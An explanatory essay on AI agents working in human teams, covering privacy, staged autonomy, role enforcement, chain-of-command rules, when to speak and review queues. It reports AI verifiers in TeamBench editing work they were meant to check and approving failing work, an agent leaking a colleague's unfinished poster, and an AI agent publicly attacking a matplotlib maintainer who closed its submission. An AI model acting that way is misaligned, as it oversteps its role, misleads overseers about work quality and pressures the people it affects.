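Some users benefited considerably, and one called the agent a "lifesaver". The agent found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which the technical lead then approved. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread. It also found a software fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

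The interviews can't show whether these benefits outweighed the trouble, because they record what people remembered and the researchers didn't measure time saved or lost. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. All worked at a company whose staff were already keen to experiment with AI. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, though they didn't help choose participants or analyse the interviews, and saw only anonymised quotations. They had also given the agent a lot of freedom to act unasked, so a more restrained agent might have caused fewer problems and found fewer faults.

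### Information that colleagues keep to themselves

One participant in the study had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, she said it was looking good and that she couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. The agent had permission to open the file, as did her colleagues, but she hadn't agreed to show it to them yet.

To protect privacy, the developers had kept one-to-one conversations out of the agent's context in group chats. This prevented some leaks but made the agent less useful. Qadri and colleagues interviewed a participant who would normally tell a programme manager something in private and expect the manager to take account of it in the group, which this agent could not do.

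Sharing the agent's memory across several channels had the opposite problem. One participant didn't want what the agent learned in a group of 20 to appear in a channel of 1,500. Another wanted it to follow the leaders' private chat but use discretion about what it repeated elsewhere. People who didn't trust its discretion moved conversations about hiring to places it couldn't see. Teams could also mark a message or document "#NoAgent" to stop the agent from reading it, but someone had to remember to do so.

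An agent can sometimes act on private information without repeating it. Suppose Olek tells the agent privately that a speaker is ill and may cancel. If Olek agrees, the agent could ask Hanne to leave that page until Friday without saying why. Hanne might still guess the reason, and in some cases even the request would reveal too much. No fixed rule settles every case, and one participant said that even the engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share broadly.

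Anthropic's course advises teams to work in public and give agents broad context, since an agent can't use what isn't written down and accessible. This works well for room plans and deadlines, but less well for speakers' fees and illnesses, because every file the agent can read is one it might share at the wrong moment.

### Earning autonomy in stages

Many participants in the Google study objected to how much the agent could do from its first day. One compared it with a junior employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well. Another said the agent hadn't "earned its space". Some teams restricted the agent themselves. One used it only for low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct.

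Qadri and colleagues propose to make this the normal arrangement. A team would set tight limits on what the agent may do unasked and relax them as it proves competent. Anthropic's course gives the same advice. For the conference team, the agent might first draft reminders for Olek to send, then send them itself and report each one, and finally decide for itself when a speaker needs one. Marta could remain in charge of payments throughout.

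A short record of success is weak evidence, though. An agent that gets 5% of reminders wrong still has about a 21% chance (0.95^30) of getting thirty in a row right. Success in one kind of task may also be a poor guide to performance in another. One participant observed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rare in people. It could be great at debugging and still get social norms wrong. A team should therefore grant autonomy separately for each kind of task and review it after an update to the underlying model.

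It also helps if the team can see what the agent has learned. One participant told the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but she did not know where in its memory the change was recorded or whether it would last.

Restricting a capable agent also has drawbacks. In the Google study, the freedom to act unasked led to both the agent's greatest successes and its worst mistakes. An agent that waited for instructions wouldn't have looked for the software fault.

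Checking also takes time. Suppose the agent writes 300 reminders, 1% of them contain a mistake, and Olek needs two minutes to check each one. He would spend ten hours to catch three mistakes. That is a poor use of his time because reminders are easy to correct, but a single mistake with a deposit could do more harm than the loss of ten hours. How much autonomy an agent should get therefore depends on how often it is right, how much harm its errors do, and how easily someone can undo them. Qadri and colleagues didn't compare teams that granted autonomy in stages with teams that granted it all at once, so the proposal rests on users' accounts and the analogy with new employees.

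### Enforcing roles

A team can tell an agent to leave approvals to Marta, or it can set up the payment system so that only Marta can approve. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with teams of three AI agents working on software and data tasks. A Planner read the full requirements but couldn't change any files. An Executor edited the files but saw only a short brief, so it depended on the Planner for the rest. A Verifier read the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then passed or failed the work. In one version, the operating system blocked each agent from doing the others' jobs. In another, the agents had only written instructions to keep to their roles.

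The two versions succeeded about equally often, but Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's work 256 times with written instructions alone and 72 times with enforced roles. A team that looks only at results could easily miss that its checker has been rewriting the work it is supposed to check. However, the Executors did more planning of their own under enforced roles, where they could no longer see the Planner's material.

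Enforcing roles did not make the checks reliable either. Across a larger set of runs with enforced roles, Verifiers approved 49% of the work that failed the benchmark's automatic tests, or 22% if runs without a verdict are included. Some Verifiers approved the work without looking at the evidence, while others repeated the Executor's claim that it was finished. In a separate comparison with one model, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. These Verifiers were small models that newer ones have surpassed, so current agents may check better.

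Dividing the work helped where a single agent struggled. The team scored 15.7 points higher than an agent working alone on the fifth of tasks where the lone agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the easier three-fifths. The team could lose information at each handover. In one analysis, about 79% of the critical details in the requirements appeared in the Planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's work. The 24% figure counts only exact traces, so the Executor may have used more.

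Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with people in the same roles. Teams of three people typically took 26 minutes and 39 recorded actions. Teams of one person and two agents typically took three minutes and two actions, and 16 of their 17 sessions ended in approval. The groups were small, and the participants chose their own tasks and roles, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it points to a limit of permissions, which can reserve the approval of an invoice for Marta but can't make her read it.

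### An AI on the organisation chart

How carefully Marta reads may depend partly on what the team calls the agent. Kropp and colleagues reported that managers caught fewer errors when an AI was presented as an employee, but the original study, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), shows that this holds only for some managers.

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and the final sample for their experiment was 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five budget documents or job descriptions that contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. The documents were the same for everyone.

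Across the sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. The effects appeared among the 23% of managers surveyed who said their organisations already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. The researchers scored each manager from 0 to 1, combining the share of real errors the manager found with the share of flagged passages that were real errors. In these organisations, managers averaged 0.44 with the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 lower with the "AI employee" label, a drop of 16%. Kropp and colleagues put the drop at 18%.

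This group also showed the shift of responsibility to the AI that Kropp and colleagues described. These managers were also 22 percentage points more likely to request another review, from a base of 50%, although the experiment penalised unnecessary requests. Some of these requests may have been sensible, since the managers had missed more errors. The human employee label produced no such drop in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the result.

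Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters where the organisation has made it credible. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that one manager's organisation had an agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Nobody can discipline Kevin or hold it legally liable, so the question draws attention away from the people who can fix the problem.

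The finding needs some caution because, if 23% of the final sample also worked in such organisations, the effect is based on about 190 people divided among three labels. Their organisations had also chosen to put AI on the chart, and differed from the rest in size and industry. The researchers found that size, industry and managers' use of AI didn't explain the pattern. These figures come from a preliminary version from March 2026, but *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the version published in July gives the same 16%.

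In Dunham's article, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for what it does wrong. In the conference team, this means putting Dev's name next to the room bookings, even though the agent makes them.

### Whose instructions count

The companies that build the models also publish rules about authority. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. An updated "chain of command" sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts.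 A new passage covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

In an earlier explanation of the approach, OpenAI wrote that models should follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit harm from a model's errors. Under the current Model Spec, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

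Anthropic's rules for its Claude models rely more on judgment. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, distinguish three "principals": Anthropic, operators who build products on its models, and users. *Understanding Principals*, an online copy of the relevant passage, gives Anthropic the highest authority. The constitution asks Claude to look past the literal instruction to people's deeper interests and intentions. It also says that when people with a proper right to oversee Claude tell it to stop an action, Claude should not undermine them, even if it is confident that it is right. Askell and Carlsmith add that this doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says.

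Suppose Marta writes in the group chat, "No more deposits until I've checked the budget." An hour later, Dev tells the agent, "Pay the €800 deposit on the second hall today, the offer ends at five." A ranking that puts OpenAI or Anthropic first, developers or operators second, and users third doesn't settle whether the agent should follow Marta or Dev, because both are users. If the agent obeyed the latest message, Dev would override Marta only because he wrote after her.

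The company that set up the agent can settle the matter in advance, for example by instructing the agent that Marta approves all spending above €500. OpenAI calls this company the developer, and Anthropic calls it the operator. Under OpenAI's rules, Dev can then direct the agent's work only within that limit, so the agent shouldn't pay. Under Anthropic's rules, the instruction would show that Marta has the right to stop the payment.

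Without such an instruction, the agent has to rely on context. Marta has handled every earlier payment, and Dev may not have seen her message. Waiting is also safer because a deposit is hard to recover. Intentions also matter under the constitution, and both colleagues presumably want a hall the team can afford, which is another reason to wait. Under either set of rules, the agent would do well to hold the payment and write to both of them: "Marta has paused deposits. Dev needs €800 for the second hall by five. Marta, do you approve it?" This keeps the decision with Marta and tells each what the other has said.

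However, waiting can also do harm. If Marta is on a flight until six, the team loses the hall. The agent knows that Marta has the right to approve and that Dev is responsible for the venue, but not who can decide while Marta is away. The team could avoid this by naming a stand-in for each approval, such as Ruth for payments, and telling the agent before the first deadline.

An agent can't always stop work when it receives conflicting instructions. Olek wants the programme in a large format so that the abstracts fit, and Joon wants it small enough for the registration envelopes. Each has told the agent to send the printer the size they prefer, and the printer needs an answer today. No money is at stake, and neither instruction is harmful. The agent can set out the two requests and their consequences, but Ruth, who is responsible for the result, must decide.

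## Choosing when to speak, act or wait

An agent that knows whom to ask still has to decide whether and when to ask. Suppose it finds a cheaper supplier of chairs while Dev is on the phone to the venue. It could reserve the chairs at once, ask Dev whether he wants them, wait until his call ends, or say nothing because he may already have a supplier.

### The expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for choosing whether to speak, act or wait. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and could offer to add a meeting to their calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the person wanted this. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or filled in the appointment without asking.

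Let $p$ be the probability that someone wants the agent's help. Let $B$ be the benefit of giving help that the person wants, compared with staying silent, and $C$ the cost of giving help that the person doesn't want. Acting gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$, so it beats silence when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Horvitz expressed the rule using four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting and the person wanting help or not. $B$ and $C$ are differences between these utilities.

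The threshold rises quickly with the number of readers. Suppose a welcome message saves one person 10 minutes, and an unwelcome one wastes 5 minutes of each reader's time. With one reader, the threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. With six readers, an unwelcome message wastes 30 minutes, and the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. So an agent that is 60% sure its message will be welcome should send it to one person but not to the whole team.

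This example leaves out the time spent reading a useful message. If only Dev needs to know about the chairs and the other five each spend 5 minutes on the message, the team loses 25 minutes to save 10. The agent should write to Dev alone, however confident it is. The example also leaves out emergencies. If a warning about the hall's fire limit would save the team 600 minutes of rework, the threshold for six readers falls to 30/630, or about 0.05.

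Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when a person is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help does more harm when the person is in a hurry, which lowers it. Repeated messages take time to read, and they may also lead people to stop reading what the agent sends.

Asking is often a good compromise. Suppose Dev takes one minute to answer "Do you still need chairs?" If he still needs them, the question reduces the gain from 10 minutes to 9. If he doesn't, he loses 1 minute rather than 5. Asking is then better than staying silent when the probability that he needs chairs is above 0.1, and acting without asking is better still only above 0.8. If the agent would otherwise post to all six people but can first check privately with one of them, posting without asking is better only above about 0.97.

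Waiting can be better still. Say there is a 60% chance that Dev wants the message. Sending it now would save 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 minutes on average. After his call, an unwanted message would take only 1 minute of his time, but a wanted one would save only 8, for an average saving of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 minutes. The agent should wait, unless the supplier's offer ends before the call does. LookOut used a simple version of this approach. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they turned to the calendar, so the program delayed its offer of help longer for longer emails.

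In slides for a course at the University of Wisconsin, Mutlu turns Horvitz's principles into four questions: whether acting is worth it, whether the system has enough information, whether the timing is right, and whether the user can stay in control. An agent can easily calculate whether to act once it has figures for how likely and how bad each outcome would be, but it has to estimate those figures from what people do.

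### Signs of a good moment

Studies of programmers provide some of the best evidence on task boundaries, the points where one piece of work ends and another begins. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added unprompted suggestions about code quality to a code editor that 15 professional developers used for five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they committed their changes, which usually marks the end of a unit of work. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared after they declined an edit by the AI.

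That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, since someone who has just rejected one suggestion may not want another, whenever it comes. An earlier study, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), also found that task boundaries worked best. Programmers engaged with 53% of the 398 unprompted interventions, were disrupted by 12%, and ignored or missed the rest. Code comments and cursor selections were less reliable signs of when to intervene, because different programmers used them for different purposes and the assistant sometimes misread what they wanted.

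In a team, one person may reach a task boundary while another is in the middle of a task. When Hanne finishes a layout, Olek may be halfway through a difficult email to a speaker.

Pauses are also ambiguous, because a silent group may be stuck, thinking or busy elsewhere. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting agent that uses a pause only to decide when it can talk without interrupting. Its reason to talk is that someone has misstated or can't find a fact covered in a document it read beforehand, and it first gives the group a few turns to fix the problem. In artificial conversations with planted errors, the agent stayed silent in 97% of cases where people corrected themselves. It intervened in 91% of cases where the group lacked a fact and 77% where someone had misstated one.

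The researchers also tried the agent in live meetings with 23 people, who preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for permission to speak. Nearly all also wanted the source shown on the screen. The method depends on a document that settles the question, so it would work for the fire limit but not for a disagreement about the opening speaker.

A deadline limits how long the agent can wait. But people are often most absorbed in their work, and most in need of help, just before a deadline, so Horvitz's two adjustments conflict. If the agent notices on Monday that the programme has the wrong room number, it shouldn't wait until the hour before printing on Friday to say so.

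A direct question is usually the clearest sign that someone wants an answer, but they may not want it from the agent. If Joon asks the group when the hall opens, he may be hoping to hear from Dev, who knows that the caretaker is ill that week. If the agent replies within a second with the official opening time, the conversation may end before Dev sees the question.

### Deciding to stay quiet

Language models tend to speak too soon. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had groups of two to four people plan trips or discuss research in a text chat. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or a piece of evidence, and marked the best point in the chat for each one, along with the range of acceptable points.

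All participants in a group chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% everyone found at least one point acceptable. They tended to agree when a message had an obvious place, for example after a question about a bus fare.

The researchers then gave the messages to 15 models. When the models could see the whole conversation, 58% of their choices were points that at least one participant considered best. This fell to 19% when they had to decide turn by turn, as a real agent would. They spoke before any participant would have accepted the message in 46% of cases, and after the last acceptable point in only 1%. People who hadn't taken part in the chats did a little better when deciding turn by turn, choosing a best point 24% of the time and speaking too early 40% of the time.

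Letting the models see five turns ahead raised their score only to 22%, so a short delay wouldn't solve the problem. Their written reasoning suggests a cause. In 93% of cases, the only reason they gave for speaking was that the message was relevant, and they considered waiting in about one case in 700. In Horvitz's terms, they estimated the benefit of speaking now but rarely compared it with the benefit of speaking later.

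Wang and colleagues point out that participants made their choices with hindsight, and that a real message might have changed the conversation. Participants also rejected only 44 of the 1,091 placements they considered, so the test provides little evidence of whether an agent can recognise a message that nobody wants at any time.

Training can also make agents too quiet. *When2Speak* (2026) fine-tuned four open models to choose between speaking and staying silent. The models spoke in less than 1% of the cases where they should have stayed quiet, but they missed 74% to 79% of the moments when they should have spoken. That may be acceptable in a chat about poster colours, but it would be a poor setting for safety warnings or for a customer service AI that needs to pass a case to a person in time.

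OpenAI tried to teach ChatGPT this kind of restraint for group chats of up to 20 people, which it began piloting in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT followed the conversation and used its context to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Anyone in the chat could call on it by writing "ChatGPT" in a message, and each group could set custom instructions for it.

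The announcement did not explain further how the system made the decision or report how often it was right. ChatGPT could also react with an emoji, which takes less attention than a message. Reactions can still mislead people. The Google teams found that colleagues took their agent's reaction to mean that it was dealing with a problem. OpenAI began retiring group chats on 9 July 2026. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplicity as the reason and says the company is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative.

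### Interruptions in an escape room

In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre et al. (2026), from Virginia Tech and the Honda Research Institute, put agents that act without being prompted into teams working under a time limit. They recruited six groups of four colleagues. Each group worked on three escape-room puzzles of up to 20 minutes each, with the clues split across two screens so that people had to talk to each other.

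In one session, the group worked without AI. In another, it had a "peer" agent called Ava, which offered an idea about the puzzle every three minutes and answered typed questions. In the remaining session, a "facilitator" called Fiona suggested how to divide the work, gave time reminders and summarised the discussion. The researchers varied the order and paired each puzzle with each condition twice.

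Groups scored highest with Fiona and lowest with Ava. That difference was statistically significant, but neither score differed significantly from the score without AI. People also reported a heavier workload with Ava than with Fiona or without AI. Yet they rated Ava as more helpful to their coordination and didn't credit Fiona for their better results. Ava's ideas were easy to notice, while Fiona's reminders blended into what the group was already doing. A team that judges agents only by asking its members may therefore choose the one that produces worse results.

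In a later paper, *Towards Supporting Mediators in Human–Agent Collaboration*, Mukhopadhyay and Luther (2026) sorted the difficulties into those concerning the content of the interventions, their timing and the agent's position in the team.

Ava and Fiona often gave the wrong kind of help. The researchers deliberately gave Ava imperfect ideas, about half of which linked the right parts of the puzzle. Ava presented them confidently without giving reasons. One participant trusted them completely and blamed the team for not understanding. Fiona's summaries were accurate enough but mostly repeated what people had just said.

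Whether participants welcomed the same sort of message depended on when it arrived. Nine of the 24 participants valued Ava's ideas when the group was stuck. But 14 said that Ava disrupted their work, and one participant described the group's reaction as "not right now". Summaries that arrived a couple of minutes after the discussion were out of date. Fiona's advice on how to organise the work had more effect when it came early. The two groups that met Fiona in their first session treated its suggestions almost as rules and kept using them in later sessions, including those without Fiona.

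Because of Ava's position, people typed questions to it without telling the others, who then had to ask what Ava had said. Seven participants said they had engaged less with their teammates as a result. Some groups stopped dividing the work and focused together on Ava's latest idea instead.

The scores come from only six groups, and the two agents differed in many ways besides their roles, so the scores are weak evidence about facilitators and peers in general. Both agents also spoke at fixed times, so the experiment didn't test how well a better-timed agent would do. Mukhopadhyay and Luther recommend that agents help when a team stalls and hold back when its work is going well, and other researchers have tried agents with such triggers in student teams. Participants also suggested simpler approaches, such as an agent that speaks only when someone calls on it.

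### Working while people are away

On Friday at four, the agent asks Ruth whether the reception should be in the hall or the garden. Ruth has already left for the weekend. The agent assumes the garden because last year's reception was there, so it changes the room plan, asks the caterer for a quote for outdoor tables and rewrites the programme. On Monday, Ruth replies "the hall", so the three documents are consistent with one another but all wrong.

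The essay *When AI Never Sleeps* uses the term "empty interval" for the time between a request and its reply. People do other work while they wait, and they have a rough sense of how long a colleague will take. An agent may instead keep building on its own guesses, so the agent and the person have different understandings of the project by the time the reply comes. For example, someone may think she is answering a small open question without knowing that a weekend's work now depends on her answer.

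Errors also accumulate. If each of the agent's guesses has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that seven independent guesses are all correct is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

A team could require checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work. This limits how much can go wrong unnoticed, but the agent might wait from Friday to Monday for a review, and people may approve work without reading it if checkpoints are frequent. Batched updates save more attention. If each interruption takes 5 minutes of a team member's time, plus a minute to answer each question, twelve separate questions take 72 minutes, while twelve in one message take 17. But the agent can still build on a bad guess before anyone reads the batch.

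The agent could also take only steps that are easy to reverse, such as drafting a document or placing a free hold on a room, so that it can work all weekend. But somebody still has to undo the work if the agent guessed wrong, and other people may act on a draft that looks finished. The request to the caterer would be hard to take back, because the caterer may spend an hour on the quote.

These remedies cover each other's weaknesses fairly well. The agent could prepare the garden plan in a separate copy, stop before it contacts the caterer, and begin Monday's message with "I've assumed the reception is in the garden. If that's wrong, you can discard this draft." Ruth can then correct the most important guess first, and nobody outside the team will have acted on it.

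The problem grows when several agents depend on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for missing information, continue with other work, or ask a human they all share. In the model, agents did best when they could keep working after asking and withdraw questions they had since answered themselves. Being able to withdraw questions made them ask more often but improved the overall result, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use people's time.

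The researchers recommend that one system coordinate all the questions and weigh each one against the attention it takes. Their model allows one answer per period, but they note that people often answer several questions in one sitting, so the questions should be ready when the person checks in. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) similarly proposes a fixed budget of the user's attention for each task.

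### When early information makes reports less truthful

An agent's messages can also change what people tell it. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of two regional managers adjusting their plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less. Each also has a private preference. A keen manager wants a bigger change than headquarters does, and a cautious one wants a smaller change. An assistant has the company's forecast, which determines how big the change should be.

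The assistant shares the forecast, the managers send their reports, and the assistant passes these on unchanged. Each manager then decides what to do. Both managers want to stay close to their own preferred change without being too far from the other's.

Suppose the forecast calls for a change of size $\theta$. A keen manager wants $\theta + 1$ and a cautious one wants $\theta - 1$. Let $\gamma$ be the weight that managers put on matching each other, here 0.2. In the model, a manager's report moves the colleague by $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or one sixth, of the change the manager appears to want. The cautious manager wants the colleague to move by the full amount, and so is tempted to exaggerate.

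| Forecast | Change the cautious manager wants | Colleague's move after an honest report | Colleague's move if the manager poses as keen | Better for the cautious manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.35 | Honesty |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | Exaggeration |

If the cautious manager posed as keen, the colleague would go much too far under the lower forecast, but close to where the manager wants them under the higher one. A cautious manager would therefore pose as keen only when the forecast is above 1.2, or $1 + \gamma$. The colleague knows this, so above that point they learn nothing from what either manager says about preferences. Both managers still report local conditions honestly, because both want to move in the direction headquarters favours.

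The assistant can preserve honesty by giving a vague forecast. If it says only that the forecast lies between about 1.1 and 1.3, the managers plan for the average of 1.2, and at that level a cautious manager gains nothing by exaggerating. The company gives up some precision for better information about what each manager will do.

That trade is worthwhile only when $\gamma$, the weight managers put on matching each other, is below $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. Above that, the company does better to share the whole forecast at the start and hear only about local conditions. Managers who match each other closely would use information about preferences to accommodate each other's private wishes, which moves both plans away from what the company wants. Full early sharing is also best when all the possible forecasts lie on one side of the switching point, because vagueness then can't improve the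 reports.

Even where vagueness helps, it may not help much. In one numerical example with $\gamma$ at 0.3, sharing the full forecast early reduced the company's losses by about 3.3% compared with letting managers talk to each other without it. Withholding the best choice of details added only about 0.07% to that reduction. The best policy for the company can also leave the managers worse off than if they had talked directly, because they value each other's accommodation more than the company does.

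Timing matters more when a cautious manager might want to move in the opposite direction from headquarters. Suppose the forecast can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the assistant will say only whether it is in the lower half, which averages 0.5, or the upper half, which averages 1.5. If the managers hear "lower" before they report, a cautious one wants a change of −0.5 and has a reason to misstate even the local conditions. If they report first, the cautious manager has to allow for both possibilities, and honesty is better on balance because the gain from it in the upper half outweighs the loss in the lower half. Once they have reported, the assistant can release the forecast in time for both managers to use it.

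Sinchaisri and Wang have no data from real teams, and they assume that managers calculate their interests exactly and settle on whichever pattern of reporting suits the company best. When colleagues want different things, the result gives an agent a reason to collect their reports before it shares a forecast. If Olek wants a bigger conference than Ruth does and Joon wants a smaller one, the agent could ask Olek and Joon what they are seeing before it posts its attendance estimate. If they all want the same thing, the model gives no reason to hold the estimate back, and a delay would only leave them less time to plan.

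## How faster individual work can slow the whole

The conference agent can write a speaker's biography for the programme in a few seconds, a job that used to take Olek ten minutes. But Hanne has to cut each one to fit the page, and she stops to ask Olek whenever a fact looks wrong, so she has more work than when he wrote them himself. Olek would miss this extra work if he judged the agent only by how many biographies it produces.

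Olek is looking at local efficiency, the speed or output of one member's part of the work, not counting its effects on others. Ruth cares about the team outcome, the result for the whole group, including the time and effort of everyone involved.

### Counting the costs to others

Let $G$ be the time the agent saves on its own part of the work. Let $K$, $W$ and $R$ be the time that other people lose to checking, waiting and rework as a result. The effect on the team is then

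$$\text{change in team outcome} = G - (K + W + R)$$

Suppose the agent saves Olek 6 hours a week. Hanne spends 2 extra hours checking biographies, Joon loses 1.5 hours because he can't print the badges until she finishes, and Dev spends 3 hours replacing door signs that have misspelled names. Together they lose 6.5 hours, so the team is half an hour worse off.

The sum is rough, because Joon's wait does no harm if he has other work, and an hour of Hanne's time matters more the day before printing than a week earlier. But an agent rewarded only for $G$ has no reason to keep the other three terms small. It will send Hanne full-length biographies because trimming them wouldn't improve its score. A customer service department can make the same mistake if it counts every customer who never reached a person as a success, including those who gave up. Colleagues may also have to repair low-quality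 AI text, the subject of Walther's *AI Workslop* (2026).

Common training methods can encourage this. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, point out that developers usually train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, one output at a time. In their notation, the model maximises a reward $r(x, y)$ for an output $y$, given an input $x$. They propose to reward the whole course of the work instead:

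$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the work. The reward for each step depends on the current situation, what the person and the AI each do, and everything that happened before. Under the usual reward, finishing a biography with two guessed facts may score higher than asking Olek a question, because it looks more helpful. Asking can score higher under the proposed reward, which also accounts for the corrections a wrong guess would cause later.

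The proposal draws on a workshop with 70 participants, and Chen and colleagues offer no experiment to test it. Their formula also includes only one person. If that person is Olek, the agent could learn to save his time over the whole project and still leave the trimming to Hanne. The reward would also have to include her time, which is harder to measure because software can count biographies but nobody records the ten minutes she spends fixing one.

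### A queue for one reviewer

Waiting is the easiest of these costs to underestimate. Suppose one reviewer checks every text before it goes out and can handle 10 items an hour, or one every six minutes on average. In the simplest queue model, items arrive at random moments, some take longer than others, and the reviewer deals with them in order of arrival. If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ items an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, the mean time in hours from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

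$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

provided that $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$. With 8 arrivals an hour, the mean time is 1/2 hour. If an agent helps everyone write faster and arrivals rise to 9.5, it is 1/0.5 = 2 hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in the system | Mean number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
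| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

The review still takes six minutes, and the rest of the time is waiting. With 8 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has 12 spare minutes in an average hour to work through items that arrived in a bunch. With 9.5, the reviewer has only 3 spare minutes, so each bunch takes much longer to clear. At 10 or more, the queue never settles, and with 12 arrivals an hour it grows by 16 items in an eight-hour day.

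The team does finish more work, 9.5 items an hour rather than 8. A two-hour wait hardly matters if the items are texts for next year's website. But if they are replies that the venue needs within an hour, about 61% will now be late, compared with 14% before.

Someone who adds an item to the queue mainly notices how long that item takes, but the total delay to other people's items can be much larger. In this model, the mean number of items in the system is $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$, which grows at the rate $\mu/(\mu-\lambda)^2$ as arrivals increase. At 8 arrivals an hour, each extra item adds 2.5 hours of time in the system, made up of 0.5 hours for itself and 2 hours for other items. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, each extra item adds 40 hours, including 38 for other items.

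These averages describe a queue that has been running for a long time. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the queue would take several working weeks to approach them, so a reviewer who clears it every evening would see shorter waits. The model also leaves out that people may send less work when they can see the reviewer is busy.

The agent can help the reviewer as well as the writers, for instance by linking each claim to its source and marking what has changed since the last version. If the reviewer can then handle 12 items an hour and 9.5 arrive, the mean time is 24 minutes, which is shorter than before the agent came. To keep the mean time at 30 minutes, the reviewer's capacity has to rise by as many items an hour as arrivals do, in this case to 11.5, so the average review would have to take 5.2 minutes instead of 6.

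But if the agent's texts are harder to check and the reviewer can handle only 9 an hour, items arriving at the original rate of 8 an hour take an hour each on average instead of half an hour. Rework also adds to the queue. Suppose the reviewer works at the original speed but sends back 15% of items, and the corrected versions rejoin the queue at once. With 8 new items an hour, each then takes 2 hours on average, counting repeat reviews, the same as if 9.5 new items arrived every hour and none came back.

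### Reviewers in science and software

Scientific publishing is already short of reviewers. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences, received 10.4 times as many submissions in 2024 as in 2014, without a matching increase in reviewers. Much of that growth came before AI could write a passable paper. But AI is now adding submissions to a review system with little spare capacity, which is when each extra submission causes the most delay.

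Open-source software depends on volunteers in a similar way. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, described one case on his blog in February 2026. An AI agent had submitted a change to make part of the library run faster. The maintainers had reserved the task for human newcomers as an easy first contribution, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent then published a post attacking him.

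The maintainers left this small change open so that somebody could learn how the project works. Experienced maintainers could have made it themselves, probably in less time than it takes to guide a beginner through it. A few of the people who learn this way may later review other people's code. An agent that takes such tasks lengthens the review queue and may also leave the project with fewer future reviewers.

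The project had decided what the task was for, and an agent that understood its own role would have left the task alone or asked first. That holds even though users would benefit from a faster library, and reserving tasks for newcomers achieves little if they rarely stay. The account does come from the person the agent attacked, so it may be one-sided.

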